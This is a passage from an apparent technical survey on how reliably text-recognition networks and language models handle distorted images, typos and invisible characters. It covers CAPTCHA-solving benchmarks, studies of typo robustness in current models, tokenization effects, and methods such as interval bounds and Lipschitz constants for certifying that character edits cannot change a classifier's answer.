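This can reject safe text. In the example, turning either "c" into a blank is harmless, but turning both into blanks gives "at". The procedure includes that combination even if no single distortion can produce it. Checking pictures separately overstates the misread count for the same reason.

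Shao and colleagues tested the first 200 correctly read images in each of six collections. The table gives the average share they certified.

| Network | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC decoder | 96.8% | 72.7% | 39.5% | – |
| Attention decoder | 90.7% | 59.8% | 29.3% | – |
| ViTSTR | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 25.8% |

These figures exclude images the network misread before any distortion, so verified accuracy would be lower. The averages also combine collections with very different results. At ε = 0.005, the certified share for ViTSTR was 74.5% on the easiest collection and 41.0% on the hardest.

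Some of the uncertified images may be safe. The bounds for an LSTM become looser at every step, and the certified share fell sharply for both LSTM-based networks once the text was longer than nine characters. The drop was smaller for ViTSTR, which does not process the characters in sequence. ViTSTR was also the fastest to certify, at 14 seconds per image, compared with 49 for the CTC decoder and 92 for the attention decoder. All three networks were small, with about 500,000 to 700,000 parameters, and the publicly available pretrained versions of ViTSTR were too large for the study.

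Training on attacked images considerably raised the share of readings that the researchers could certify, but lowered ordinary accuracy. They could certify nearly all of the readings with the highest confidence.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.005 lets each pixel change by little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 shades. The bent letters and noisy backgrounds of a text CAPTCHA change many pixels by far more, so these certificates do not show that a network can read one.

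Shao and colleagues certify only that the output text stays exactly the same. For document reading, a weaker certificate might be more useful, such as a proof that the output stays within two edits of the original text. With the CTC decoder, the largest Levenshtein distance over all decoded combinations would give such a bound.

### How often machines solve CAPTCHAs

Research on CAPTCHAs mostly measures average success on a set of test puzzles. Distorted text is now only a small part of these sets. It makes up 8% of the 61,464 CAPTCHAs that Zhang and Zhou (2025) collected from 31 vendors for *CAPTURE*. They also cite a 2014 result in which recognition software solved text CAPTCHAs with over 99% accuracy, while people managed 33%.

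That result doesn't apply to every kind of distorted text. In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested models and people on 20 types of CAPTCHA, three of which show characters in a distorted picture. They tested one of the models, a small vision-language model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before and after training it on each type. The table shows how often each solver succeeded within two attempts.

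| Type | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after training | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted word | 2.0% | 98.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| Classic characters | 2.5% | 32.5% | 14.0% | 93.0% |
| Arithmetic in characters | 36.5% | 70.0% | 36.0% | 99.0% |

The trained model beat people on distorted words but did far worse than people on classic character strings. One possible reason is that a reader can guess an unclear letter from the rest of a word, but not from the rest of a random string. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

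Errors on repeated attempts can depend strongly on each other. Gemini solved 14.0% of the classic strings within two attempts and 15.0% within five, but would have solved about 31% within five if its attempts had been independent. People improved from 93.0% to 99.5%. The model apparently keeps failing on the same pictures, while people often correct their mistakes.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, estimate success over several attempts by assuming that the attempts are independent. They also assume a new puzzle each time, which makes independence more reasonable than it would be for repeated attempts at the same picture. The estimate could still be too high if all the puzzles shown to one visitor share a feature that the model handles badly.

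*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. When asked to copy a short code from a picture, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored 100%, Grok-4 scored 97.75%, and the other three models scored between 42.25% and 82.5%. This text task had no harder version, so the perfect scores don't show how much more distortion those four models could handle.

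Other text is much harder for them. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 56.8% for GPT-5.4 across several kinds of puzzle. It lists reading distorted text among the weaknesses of general-purpose systems, though GPT-5.4 was competitive on compact text puzzles. In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), people recognised every altered Chinese idiom and English word, while models typically got fewer than 5% of the idioms exactly right and at most 20% of the English words.

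*A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026) reports that conventional recognition software identified between 0.06% and 19.87% of the characters in a text CAPTCHA, depending on the design. If errors were independent, software that identified 19.87% of characters would read a full six-character string about once in 16,000 attempts. If its successes were concentrated in a few easy images, it could read up to 19.87% of strings in full. An AI-operated browser solved no complete strings in a small trial, which the paper treats only as preliminary evidence.

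Many newer CAPTCHAs require the visitor to click, drag or count instead of typing text. In the tests by Song and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on text but 55.5% on clicking icons in the right order. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 interactive types, none with distorted text. Three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2% of the puzzles, and people solved 94.1%. A much smaller model, trained for the task, solved 71.7%.

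Scores on interactive puzzles depend on more than perception. Before training, the small model solved 56.6% of the puzzles that submitted automatically but at most 0.5% of any type that required pressing a submit button. Its main problem was failing to finish the procedure, which a bound on misread characters would not measure.

### Site owners and document readers

Site owners want puzzles that people can solve and machines can't. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) found that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every model it tested did much worse. The gap was wider on a newer set in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), where people solved 98.8% in an average of 31 seconds, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 5.9% and cost about $3,122 to run on the whole set. Wang and colleagues redesigned one puzzle to require precise pointing and counting, and the success rate of leading models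 fell from over 95% to 0%.

A verifier can't turn such results into a security guarantee for the site owner, because it checks one fixed network against every distortion in a set. Proving that a CAPTCHA is secure would require showing that no program, including those that do not exist yet, could solve a fixed set of puzzles. One model's failure can be weak evidence of security, as Qwen's jump from 2.0% to 98.5% on distorted words shows.

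A worst-case result about a solver is also of little use to a site owner, who cares about the solver's average success rate on the puzzles the site actually shows and the cost of each attempt. A program that succeeds one time in three can open many accounts, even if a proof shows that some distortion would always defeat it.

Stronger distortion also makes CAPTCHAs harder for people. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, people failed 16% of distorted words on the first attempt. Someone who can't see the image may depend on software to read text aloud, but a text CAPTCHA is meant to be unreadable by software.

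Archives, banks and other organisations that process documents also want software that copes with poor images, but they need it to report what is on the page. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with conventional recognition systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The vision-language models sometimes produced fluent text that the page did not support. When the researchers altered characters in a controlled way, every vision-language model's output moved further from the displayed text than either conventional system's did. Plausible wrong words are particularly harmful because a proofreader may not notice them.

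For these users, a perfect benchmark score is a weaker guarantee than a certificate. If a reader makes no errors on 400 randomly chosen images, its true error rate on similar images could still be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. The test also doesn't measure the effect of a scanner fault that was absent from the sample. A certificate covers every distortion within its limit, but only for the image that the verifier checked.

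## Altered characters and the understanding of text

Text recognition software often passes its output to another network, which sorts it, answers questions about it or acts on it. Typing mistakes reach such a network in the same form, as a string that differs from the intended one in a few characters. For a network f, a text x and a limit k, the worst-case requirement is

f(x′) = f(x) for every string x′ with d_L(x, x′) ≤ k,

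where d_L is the Levenshtein distance. The largest k that satisfies it is one less than the robustness radius, now counted in edits instead of flips. If a language model writes free text, someone must also decide when two answers count as the same. Most researchers avoid this problem by asking for a letter or a number.

### How many strings the requirement covers

In a text of 100 characters over an alphabet of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space), an adversary who can only substitute characters has 26 options at each position, so 2,600 strings differ from the original in exactly one character. Two changes give 3,346,200 strings, because there are 4,950 pairs of positions and 26² = 676 ways to fill each pair. Three changes give 161,700 × 17,576, or about 2.84 billion.

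A model that takes a tenth of a second per text would process the first group in under five minutes, the second in about four days, and the third in nine years.

Insertions and deletions add more strings. A 100-character string has 101 places to insert one of 27 symbols, but 100 of these 2,727 insertions duplicate another, because inserting a second "e" before or after an existing "e" gives the same string. That leaves 2,627 strings, and deleting one character adds at most 100. Together with the 2,600 substitutions, a single edit can produce up to 5,327 strings, about twice as many as substitutions alone.

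### Edits that should change the answer

Some of these strings differ in meaning from the original. Changing one letter turns "The drug is not approved for children" into "The drug is now approved for children". A network that classifies whether children may take the drug should output no for the first sentence and yes for the second. To meet the requirement for k = 1, it must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. As with parity, better training can't remove this conflict.

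Whether a string with an altered number belongs in the perturbation set depends on the task. One substitution turns "Take 10 mg" into "Take 70 mg", and one insertion turns it into "Take 100 mg". If the network sorts prescriptions from invoices, all three strings should get the same label, and it is sensible to require this. If it checks doses against a limit of 20 mg, the label should change.

The string "Take 10 mg after brekfast" is missing a letter, but the writer's meaning is still clear. Almost any network other than a spelling checker should treat it like the correctly spelled string.

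The Levenshtein distance is 1 for each of these edits. It can also be large when the meaning stays the same, as with "10" and "ten", which are three edits apart. A guarantee for k = 2 would therefore cover an added zero that makes a dose ten times too large, but not "10" written as "ten". Researchers use the distance because a computer can calculate it, whereas nobody has a formula for unchanged meaning. The alternative is the error-region test that Diochnos and colleagues recommend, which counts only answers that are wrong for the altered string, but it would require knowing the right answer for each of several million strings.

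The rest of a sentence often shows which word the writer intended. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) tested this on words that become identical if you ignore the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". They found 1,372 such words among the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. They then hid these words in about 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, a language model from 2018, choose between the candidates. BERT picked the original word 96.58% of the time.

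Some pairs are much harder than the average. Accuracy was 99.7% for "form" but 39.1% for "spectre", where the alternative was "sceptre". Words with different grammatical roles are easy to tell apart, but "not" and "now" are harder because both fit "The drug is ___ approved". BERT also received the rest of each sentence without errors, so the experiment measures how informative intact context is. A network that reads damaged text has less context to use.

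### Narrower sets of edits

Many researchers test only with edits that a typist might make. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator called MulTypo that follows the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages. It replaces a character only with the key to its left or right, swaps two neighbouring letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, and never alters the first letter of a word. It also inserts and deletes characters. Volunteers and paid participants judged whether the errors looked natural. English readers accepted on average 10.0 of 15 sentences, compared with 4.8 for errors that ignored the keyboard. Arabic readers saw no significant difference between the two kinds of error.

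*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) alters text by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key in any direction or by doubling it, so "a" may become q, w, s, z, x or "aa". In programming tasks it alters only the written description, not the code, because changing a character in code can produce a different program or an invalid one.

*Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses several sets of changes: replacing a character with one of up to eight surrounding keys, replacing it with one of five accented look-alikes, deleting characters, and inserting any of 48 invisible characters. The table shows the largest number of strings that some of these sets allow for a 100-character text.

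| Change allowed at each character | Options | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other of 27 symbols | 26 | 2,600 | 3,346,200 | 2.84 billion |
| A surrounding key | 8 | 800 | 316,800 | 82.8 million |
| An accented look-alike | 5 | 500 | 123,750 | 20.2 million |
| The key to the left or right | 2 | 200 | 19,800 | 1.29 million |
| An invisible character after it | 48 | 4,800 | 11,404,800 | 17.9 billion |

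The last set is larger than the first, although its strings all look the same to a person. The two sets share no strings, because those in the last set contain invisible characters, which aren't among the 27 symbols.

Keyboard rules remove some of the hard cases. The letters t and w are not neighbours, so "not" can't become "now". But i is next to o and 1 is next to 2, so "win" can still become "won" and "1 mg" can become "2 mg". Zhao and colleagues exempt all numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three", and acknowledge that this makes the errors slightly less realistic. The exemption keeps the right answer to a maths problem the same, but it also means that their results don't cover mistyped doses.

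A narrower set of allowed changes also gives a weaker guarantee. Covering only neighbouring keys may be enough for a form that customers fill in, but not for a spam filter, because a spammer can type any character.

#### A general notation

Ma and colleagues describe all these choices in one notation. They write the set of altered texts as U(x; P, d, D), where

- P is a probability distribution over positions, which determines where changes tend to fall;
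- d is the density, the share of characters that change;
- D is the diversity, a list of allowed replacements for each character.

Deletion means replacing a character with nothing, and insertion means replacing it with itself plus another character. The ℓ∞ rule for images is the special case in which every element can be replaced with any value within ε of the original. A network is robust on x if its output for every member of U is acceptable. For a classifier, only the original label is acceptable.

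Adding a set of acceptable outputs is useful because it could in principle allow a different answer where the meaning changes. But all members of U share one set, so it still can't require different answers for "not" and "now".

P affects averages but not the worst case, except by excluding positions with probability zero. Ma and colleagues spread errors either evenly or around the middle of the text. They tested ALBERT, a small variant of BERT, after training it to sort product descriptions. With random typos in 20% of characters, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.81 with evenly spread errors and 0.88 with central ones. A worst-case score would have been the same for both, since in principle either distribution can pick any position.

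The algorithm changes exactly the stated share of characters, so robustness at a density of 20% doesn't formally imply robustness to a single typo. A Levenshtein distance limit of k, by contrast, also covers every smaller number of edits.

The experiments test random members of U. At a density of 5%, a 100-character text has five altered characters, and the eight-key rule allows up to 2.5 trillion versions. Ma and colleagues generated ten versions of each text. On a review-sorting task with two labels, BERT's score fell from 0.86 on the original texts to 0.79 at 5% typos and 0.50 at 20%, about the level of guessing. Training on altered texts raised the latter two scores to 0.85 and 0.77. This is good evidence that such training improves average behaviour under the same kind of noise, but the experiments do not test whether the model meets the formal definition of robustness.

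### From characters to tokens

In most language models, a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The network receives only each token's ID number, not its characters. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. Common words are usually one token each, and the tokenizer splits unusual strings into several.

One altered character can therefore change several tokens. Suppose "melted" is in the vocabulary and "meltde" is not. The tokenizer might cut the misspelling into "mel", "td" and "e". The network then receives three numbers that have no built-in connection to the number for "melted", and every later token shifts two places. Sperduti and Moreo point out that a model can't detect that "peorsn" contains the letters of "person" if its tokenizer treats the two as unrelated pieces.

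For this reason, a guarantee against one replaced token does not cover one altered character. Networks that take one vector per character as input, like those of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoid this problem.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, argue that this splitting is the main reason typos harm language models. In about 4,160 test cases, the amount of splitting was the best single predictor of whether a typo turned a right answer into a wrong one. Adding fillers such as "um" barely affected accuracy, although changing "Which" to "Um, which" takes five edits and swapping two letters takes only two.

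The paper's controlled experiment is less convincing. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved 69.4% of 500 maths problems when the text had no typos, 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos, and 66.2% with harmless extra words that made the text equally long. With only 500 problems, the two-point difference between typos and extra words could easily be chance. With swapped letters, which caused just as much splitting, the model solved 68.2%, more than with the extra words. In the main experiment, the same model lost 18 and 28 points to the two kinds of typo, so the controlled version reproduced only a small part of the effect it was meant to explain.

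Another experiment, in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025), tested splitting without misspelling by giving models correctly spelled maths problems with every character as its own token. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Small models had much larger drops, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%. Large models can evidently reassemble words from single letters, so splitting alone probably doesn't explain the losses that typos cause in them. However, a few odd fragments among normal words may be harder to handle than text made entirely of single letters.

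Merging inserted characters with their neighbours can do more damage than splitting words into smaller tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a capital A after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two after each. The tokenizer had joined many of the extra letters to their neighbours to form unrelated tokens. When they forced one token per character, a single A did less harm than two, as expected.

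Japanese typists enter sounds in Roman letters, which an input program converts into Japanese characters before the text reaches the tokenizer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of "tango", the word for "word". One wrong key produces "hango", which the program turns into a nonsensical mixture of two Japanese characters and the letter n, three edits from the intended text. A typist can also press all the right keys but choose the wrong word from the program's list, which can change the meaning completely. For example, "genzai" can mean "currently" or "original sin", depending on the characters.

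### Random typos in current models

Zhu and colleagues tested the most recent models in these studies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, alongside older and smaller systems. They altered one randomly chosen character in each of 10% of the words, so a 50-word question contained five errors. They did not search for damaging positions. The table gives average accuracy over four tests: yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physics (PIQA), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and school maths problems (GSM8K).

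| Model | Unaltered | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos. Spelling checkers, repair by another language model, and prompts that asked for step-by-step work did not consistently restore accuracy either.

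Accuracy fell most on maths problems, where Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues report that altered numbers account for most of these failures. If a typo changes "48 apples" to "84 apples", a model that works with 84 has read the text correctly, but the benchmark marks it wrong because the expected answer is still based on 48. Some of the measured loss therefore comes from correct answers to altered questions, which no spelling checker could repair.

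Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem because their typos never changed numbers. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and again placed the typos at random. The number of typos was 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words.

- In natural-language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At 10%, the accuracy of the Qwen models hardly changed.
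- In reading comprehension, the same models fell from just over 50% to around 45% at 10%.
- In maths problems in several languages, they fell from about 40% to about 27% at 70%.

For comparison, the four small models that Zhu and colleagues tested averaged only 19% on maths problems with neighbouring-key errors in 30% of the words. This gap is consistent with changed numbers causing much of the damage, but the models, languages and prompts also differ, so the treatment of numbers may not explain all of it.

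Zhao and colleagues also show how much the choice of edits matters. They gave the same model, Gemma-3-4B, maths problems with three kinds of error at the same rates.

| Source of the errors | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits that ignore the keyboard | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Corrections in Wikipedia's edit history | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| MulTypo | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

At a typo rate of 70%, the model's accuracy is more than three times as high with MulTypo's errors as with unrestricted ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data contained realistic typos. A claim such as "the model withstands typos in 70% of words" means little unless it specifies how the typos were generated.

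The effect of errors also depends on the language. At an error rate of 10%, Gemma's average score over all tasks rose by 2.0% in English and fell by 11.9% in Russian, relative to its score without errors. Qwen's fell by 17.5% in Bengali.

Mibayashi and Ohshima tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 Japanese multiple-choice questions, with random errors in 10% of the eligible characters or words. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% when two keys were typed in the wrong order and to 54.2% when one key was wrong. Replacing words with homophones, such as "original sin" for "currently", lowered it only to 60.5%. The researchers suggest that the rest of the question usually gave enough information. Clearly changing a word's meaning thus did much less damage than turning it into nonsense. However, the homophones came from a fixed list, and questions without any listed word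 stayed unchanged, which would also keep the average loss small.

#### Size and ordinary accuracy as predictors

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's size or its accuracy on clean text predicts its tolerance of typos. Among the instruction-tuned models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the relative loss at 10% shrank from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma to 3.7% for the largest, but for Qwen it was 5.7% for both the smallest and largest models and 8.2% in the middle of the range. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of small open models, found no clear link with size. On one reasoning test, Phi-4 had the largest drop, 9.79%, while some smaller models improved slightly.

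*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but was one of the more fragile models. Random typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced that of Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size. The exact ratio is uncertain because the comparison used 500 requests and one random set of typos.

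Very large models are also vulnerable. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), random errors in the letters that make up Korean syllables lowered the accuracy of both Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than missing spaces did.

### Changes that follow a fixed pattern

Zhuo and colleagues designed their noise to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. After every visible character they insert one, two or three invisible ones, drawn at random from 256 kinds. The pattern is the same for every question, and they do not search for the most harmful insertions. With one insertion per character, "the" becomes six tokens.

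The table shows the share of GSM8K maths problems that each model solved. DeepSeek-Reasoner and the two Qwen3 models reason before they answer.

| Model | No insertions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
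| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solves 70.6% of problems with three insertions per character, which put a 200-character problem 600 edits from the original. But the requirement can fail after a single edit, such as changing "not" to "now", so a model that tolerates many edits of one kind may not tolerate a few of another.

Some models write out a clean version of the question before answering it. Qwen3-30B with reasoning turned off attempted this without being told to in 67.3% of its answers to problems with one insertion. Its answers were right 93% of the time when the clean version was correct and 33% of the time when it wrote none. Some questions might be easier both to restore and to solve, so this comparison alone doesn't show that rewriting helps. But telling the model to remove the meaningless characters raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%,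 and adding a worked example raised it to 78.8%.

Reasoning helped here, whereas it made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to ordinary typos. This is possibly because a model can recognise and undo a regular pattern but can't recover a letter or digit that a typo has replaced. No experiment has compared the two kinds of noise on the same model. A short program that deletes invisible characters before the model reads the text would completely undo this particular pattern.

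Sperduti and Moreo's scrambling also follows a fixed rule. They keep the first and last letters of each word and put the rest in alphabetical order, so "embedding" becomes "ebddeimng". They trained small versions of BERT from scratch, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and one on sorted text, rather than testing current language models. They then compared the models' average scores on GLUE, a set of language tests. After equal training, the model trained on ordinary text scored 0.712 and the one trained on sorted text scored 0.675. With four times as much training, the sorted-text model reached 0.709, though the ordinary-text model received no extra training. The sorted-text model was still clearly worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical.

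All scrambled versions of a word that keep the same first and last letters become identical after sorting. A network that always sorts its input in this way must therefore give the same output for all of them, even in the worst case, where an adversary chooses the order. However, the network cannot distinguish "form" from "from" by spelling, and sorting provides no such protection against a wrong or missing letter.

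### Why average scores don't bound the worst case

Testing with random typos can miss a rare damaging edit, just as testing with random flips can miss a vulnerable bit. Suppose that a model answers correctly on 1,000 test texts of 100 characters each, and that exactly one of the 2,600 possible substitutions in each text changes its answer. With one random substitution per text, measured accuracy would be 99.9% or 100% in nearly every run of the test, but an adversary could make the model fail on all 1,000 texts.

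Repeating the test with new random errors doesn't help much in finding the worst case. The Korean study used two further sets of random errors, and the average accuracy moved by at most 0.07 points. In the least stable case, accuracy ranged from 43.26% to 43.83%. This shows that the averages are reliable, but it gives no information about errors rare enough for all three sets to miss.

Poor average scores are more informative because, like successful attacks, they set an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. If GPT-5.4 without reasoning scores 81.5% with random neighbouring-key errors, an adversary who may make the same number of such errors can reduce its accuracy on the same questions to 81.5% or less. This limit is probably loose, since the adversary could choose the worst errors for each question. Researchers who repeat a test could tighten the limit without further runs by reporting the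 share of questions that a model answers correctly in every run, instead of the average across runs.

Models tolerate even fewer altered characters when an attacker chooses the changes. Ma and colleagues cite experiments by Boucher and colleagues in which one well-placed invisible character greatly reduced a model's performance and three broke most models. Zhuo and colleagues needed hundreds of insertions for a similar effect on current models, though the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Mibayashi and Ohshima cite Gan and colleagues, who found that a few typos chosen to mislead language models could substantially reduce the models' performance on reasoning tasks.

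## Proving that character edits cannot change the answer

To prove that no typo changes the answer, a program can run the network on every allowed variant of the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this for all single-character edits, which produce up to 85,686 variants of one AG-News story. The check averaged 29 seconds per story on their most accurate AG-News network, but it ran out of time when they allowed two edits.

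Faster proofs bound the effect of many edits at once. They may miss some texts that are in fact safe.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper limit for every input number, then computes limits for each layer from those of the layer before. Take a neuron that outputs max(0, 2a − b), where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The value 2a − b is smallest at a = 0, b = 1 and largest at a = 1, b = 0, so it lies between −1 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 2. If the correct class's lower limit at the last layer exceeds every other class's upper limit, no allowed input changes the answer.

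For text, this method fails at the input because it bounds each bit separately. Suppose the string "cab" is written as nine bits, three per letter, over the alphabet a, b, c. If the adversary may replace one letter, there are seven possible strings, including the original. Each bit is 0 in some of these strings and 1 in others, so its limits are 0 and 1. The box with those limits contains all 27 three-letter strings, not just the seven. A proof would therefore require the network to give all 27 the same label.

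Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, avoid this by setting the limits after the first layer. They pass each one-character variant through that layer and record the lowest and highest value of every neuron. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the method as setting the limits even later, after the pooling layer, which adds up a filter's outputs over all positions in the text.

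In a convolutional network, the later start can determine whether the proof succeeds. Suppose a network has a detector at each of 100 positions. Each detector outputs 1 for the letter z and 0 otherwise, and a pooling layer adds up the outputs. The margin is 1.5 minus this sum, and the original text has no z.

- With limits set after the detectors, each detector ranges from 0 to 1, so the sum ranges from 0 to 100. The lower limit on the margin is −98.5 and the proof fails.
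- With limits set after pooling, the program computes the sum for each variant. No variant has more than one z, so the sum ranges from 0 to 1. The lower limit on the margin is 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

#### More than one substitution

Listing every variant with several substitutions would take too long, so Huang and colleagues enlarge the one-character changes. Suppose the original text is the point (0, 0), one substitution moves it to (1, 0), and another moves it to (0, 1). Doubling each change gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the point halfway between these is (1, 1), the text with both substitutions. A region that contains the original, all the doubled variants, and everything between them therefore contains every text with up to two substitutions.

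The proof of the resulting limits covers a first layer that is linear except for a final activation function. The shortcut can fail if ReLUs come before the pooling layer. Suppose two positions each contribute max(0, 1 + change) to the pooled sum, and one edit can lower either change from 0 to −1. The original sum is 2. For two edits, the shortcut doubles one change to −2, which gives a lower limit of max(0, −1) + 1 = 1. Actually making both edits gives 0, which is below that limit.

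#### Cost, insertions and deletions

The method runs the early layers once per variant. Huang and colleagues only allow a character to be replaced by one on a nearby key, which limits an AG-News story to at most 722 one-edit variants. The maximum would be the 85,686 mentioned above if they allowed every insertion, deletion and substitution.

The original method excludes insertions and deletions because each limit belongs to a numbered position, and inserting one letter at the start of a text moves all the others along by one place. After pooling, the list of numbers has the same length for every text, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues could adapt the method to include all three kinds of edit. Their version works only for a single edit because the enlargement shortcut does not work for insertions and deletions.

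The adapted version has little practical use on these networks. Only one matrix multiplication follows the pooling layer, so finishing the exact calculation for each variant takes no longer than computing interval bounds. On AG-News, the exhaustive check found that 62.07% of stories were classified correctly under every single edit. Interval bounds proved this for only 29.10% and took slightly longer.

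Intervals are more useful when training prepares the network for them. Huang and colleagues minimise

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss,

where the worst-case loss uses the right class's lower limit and the other classes' upper limits. They begin with κ = 1 and gradually reduce it to 0.25. They report that this greatly raises verified accuracy and costs little ordinary accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues could not train in this way because their sets of variants were too large, so their comparison shows the interval method at a disadvantage.

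### Limiting the effect of each edit

LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues propose, does not list any variants. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. For a constant G,

|margin(x) − margin(x′)| ≤ G × d_L(x, x′),

where d_L is the Levenshtein distance. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives a certified radius. With a margin of 2.6 and a constant of 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6, but three might lower it to −0.4, so the method certifies two edits. If there are several rival classes, it repeats the division for each and takes the smallest result.

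#### A distance for the layers in between

The method finds G by calculating how much each layer can enlarge a difference between two texts. The Levenshtein distance works only at the input, because later layers produce sequences of vectors with arbitrary values instead of characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). This is the smallest total penalty for turning one sequence into the other, where inserting or deleting a vector adds its length and replacing a vector adds the distance between the old vector and the new one.

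For example, deleting the 1 turns (3, 1, 2) into (3, 2) with a penalty of 1. Changing the 1 to a 2 and deleting the last 2 would have a total penalty of 3, so the ERP distance is 1. If each vector stands for one character, as in the nine-bit version of "cab", and its length is its largest entry, every edit has a penalty of 1 and the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

The constants of the layers multiply. A small network shows how:

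1. The embedding turns each letter into a number: a = 0.5, b = 0 and c = −0.5. The most costly edit replaces a with c or the reverse, which changes the number by 1. The factor is 1.
2. A filter computes 0.6 times each number plus 0.4 times the next, treating positions beyond the ends as 0. Each letter contributes to two outputs, with weights that add up to 1. The factor is 1.
3. A ReLU replaces negative outputs with 0, and pooling adds up the results. Neither step can enlarge a difference, so the factor is 1.
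4. The score of class 1 is the pooled sum, and the score of class 2 is always 0.4. The margin moves exactly as much as the sum, so the factor is 1.

The product is G = 1. For the text "aaaaaa", the pooled sum is 3.0 and the margin is 2.6, so the method certifies two edits. The text is actually safe against any three edits, because no three edits bring the sum below 0.4. An adversary needs four, such as the substitutions that turn the text into "cacacc" and lower the sum to 0.2. The method certifies too few edits because it computes G as if every edit did the most damage possible at every layer. In this network, the ReLU cuts off part of each change, so no single edit lowers the sum by more than 0.9.

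#### Training for a small constant

Ordinary training produces constants far too large. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, a normally trained network reached 87.2% accuracy but had a constant of 129, and the method certified none of its answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by the layer's own constant throughout training, which keeps G at 1 or below. On SST-2, this lowered accuracy to 66.6% and raised verified accuracy for one edit to 7.2%.

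They also tried adding a penalty for large constants to the training objective. With the strongest penalty, one network had a verified accuracy of 55.7% and an ordinary accuracy of 56.2%. Both figures are higher than 7.2%, but a classifier that always gives the more common label would also have a verified accuracy of 55.7% on these sentences, because no edit changes its answer. Verified accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. On AG-News, which has four equally common topics, such a classifier scores 25%. LipsLev's verified accuracy there is above 25% for one edit (38.80%) but below it for two (13.93%).

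#### Results on four collections

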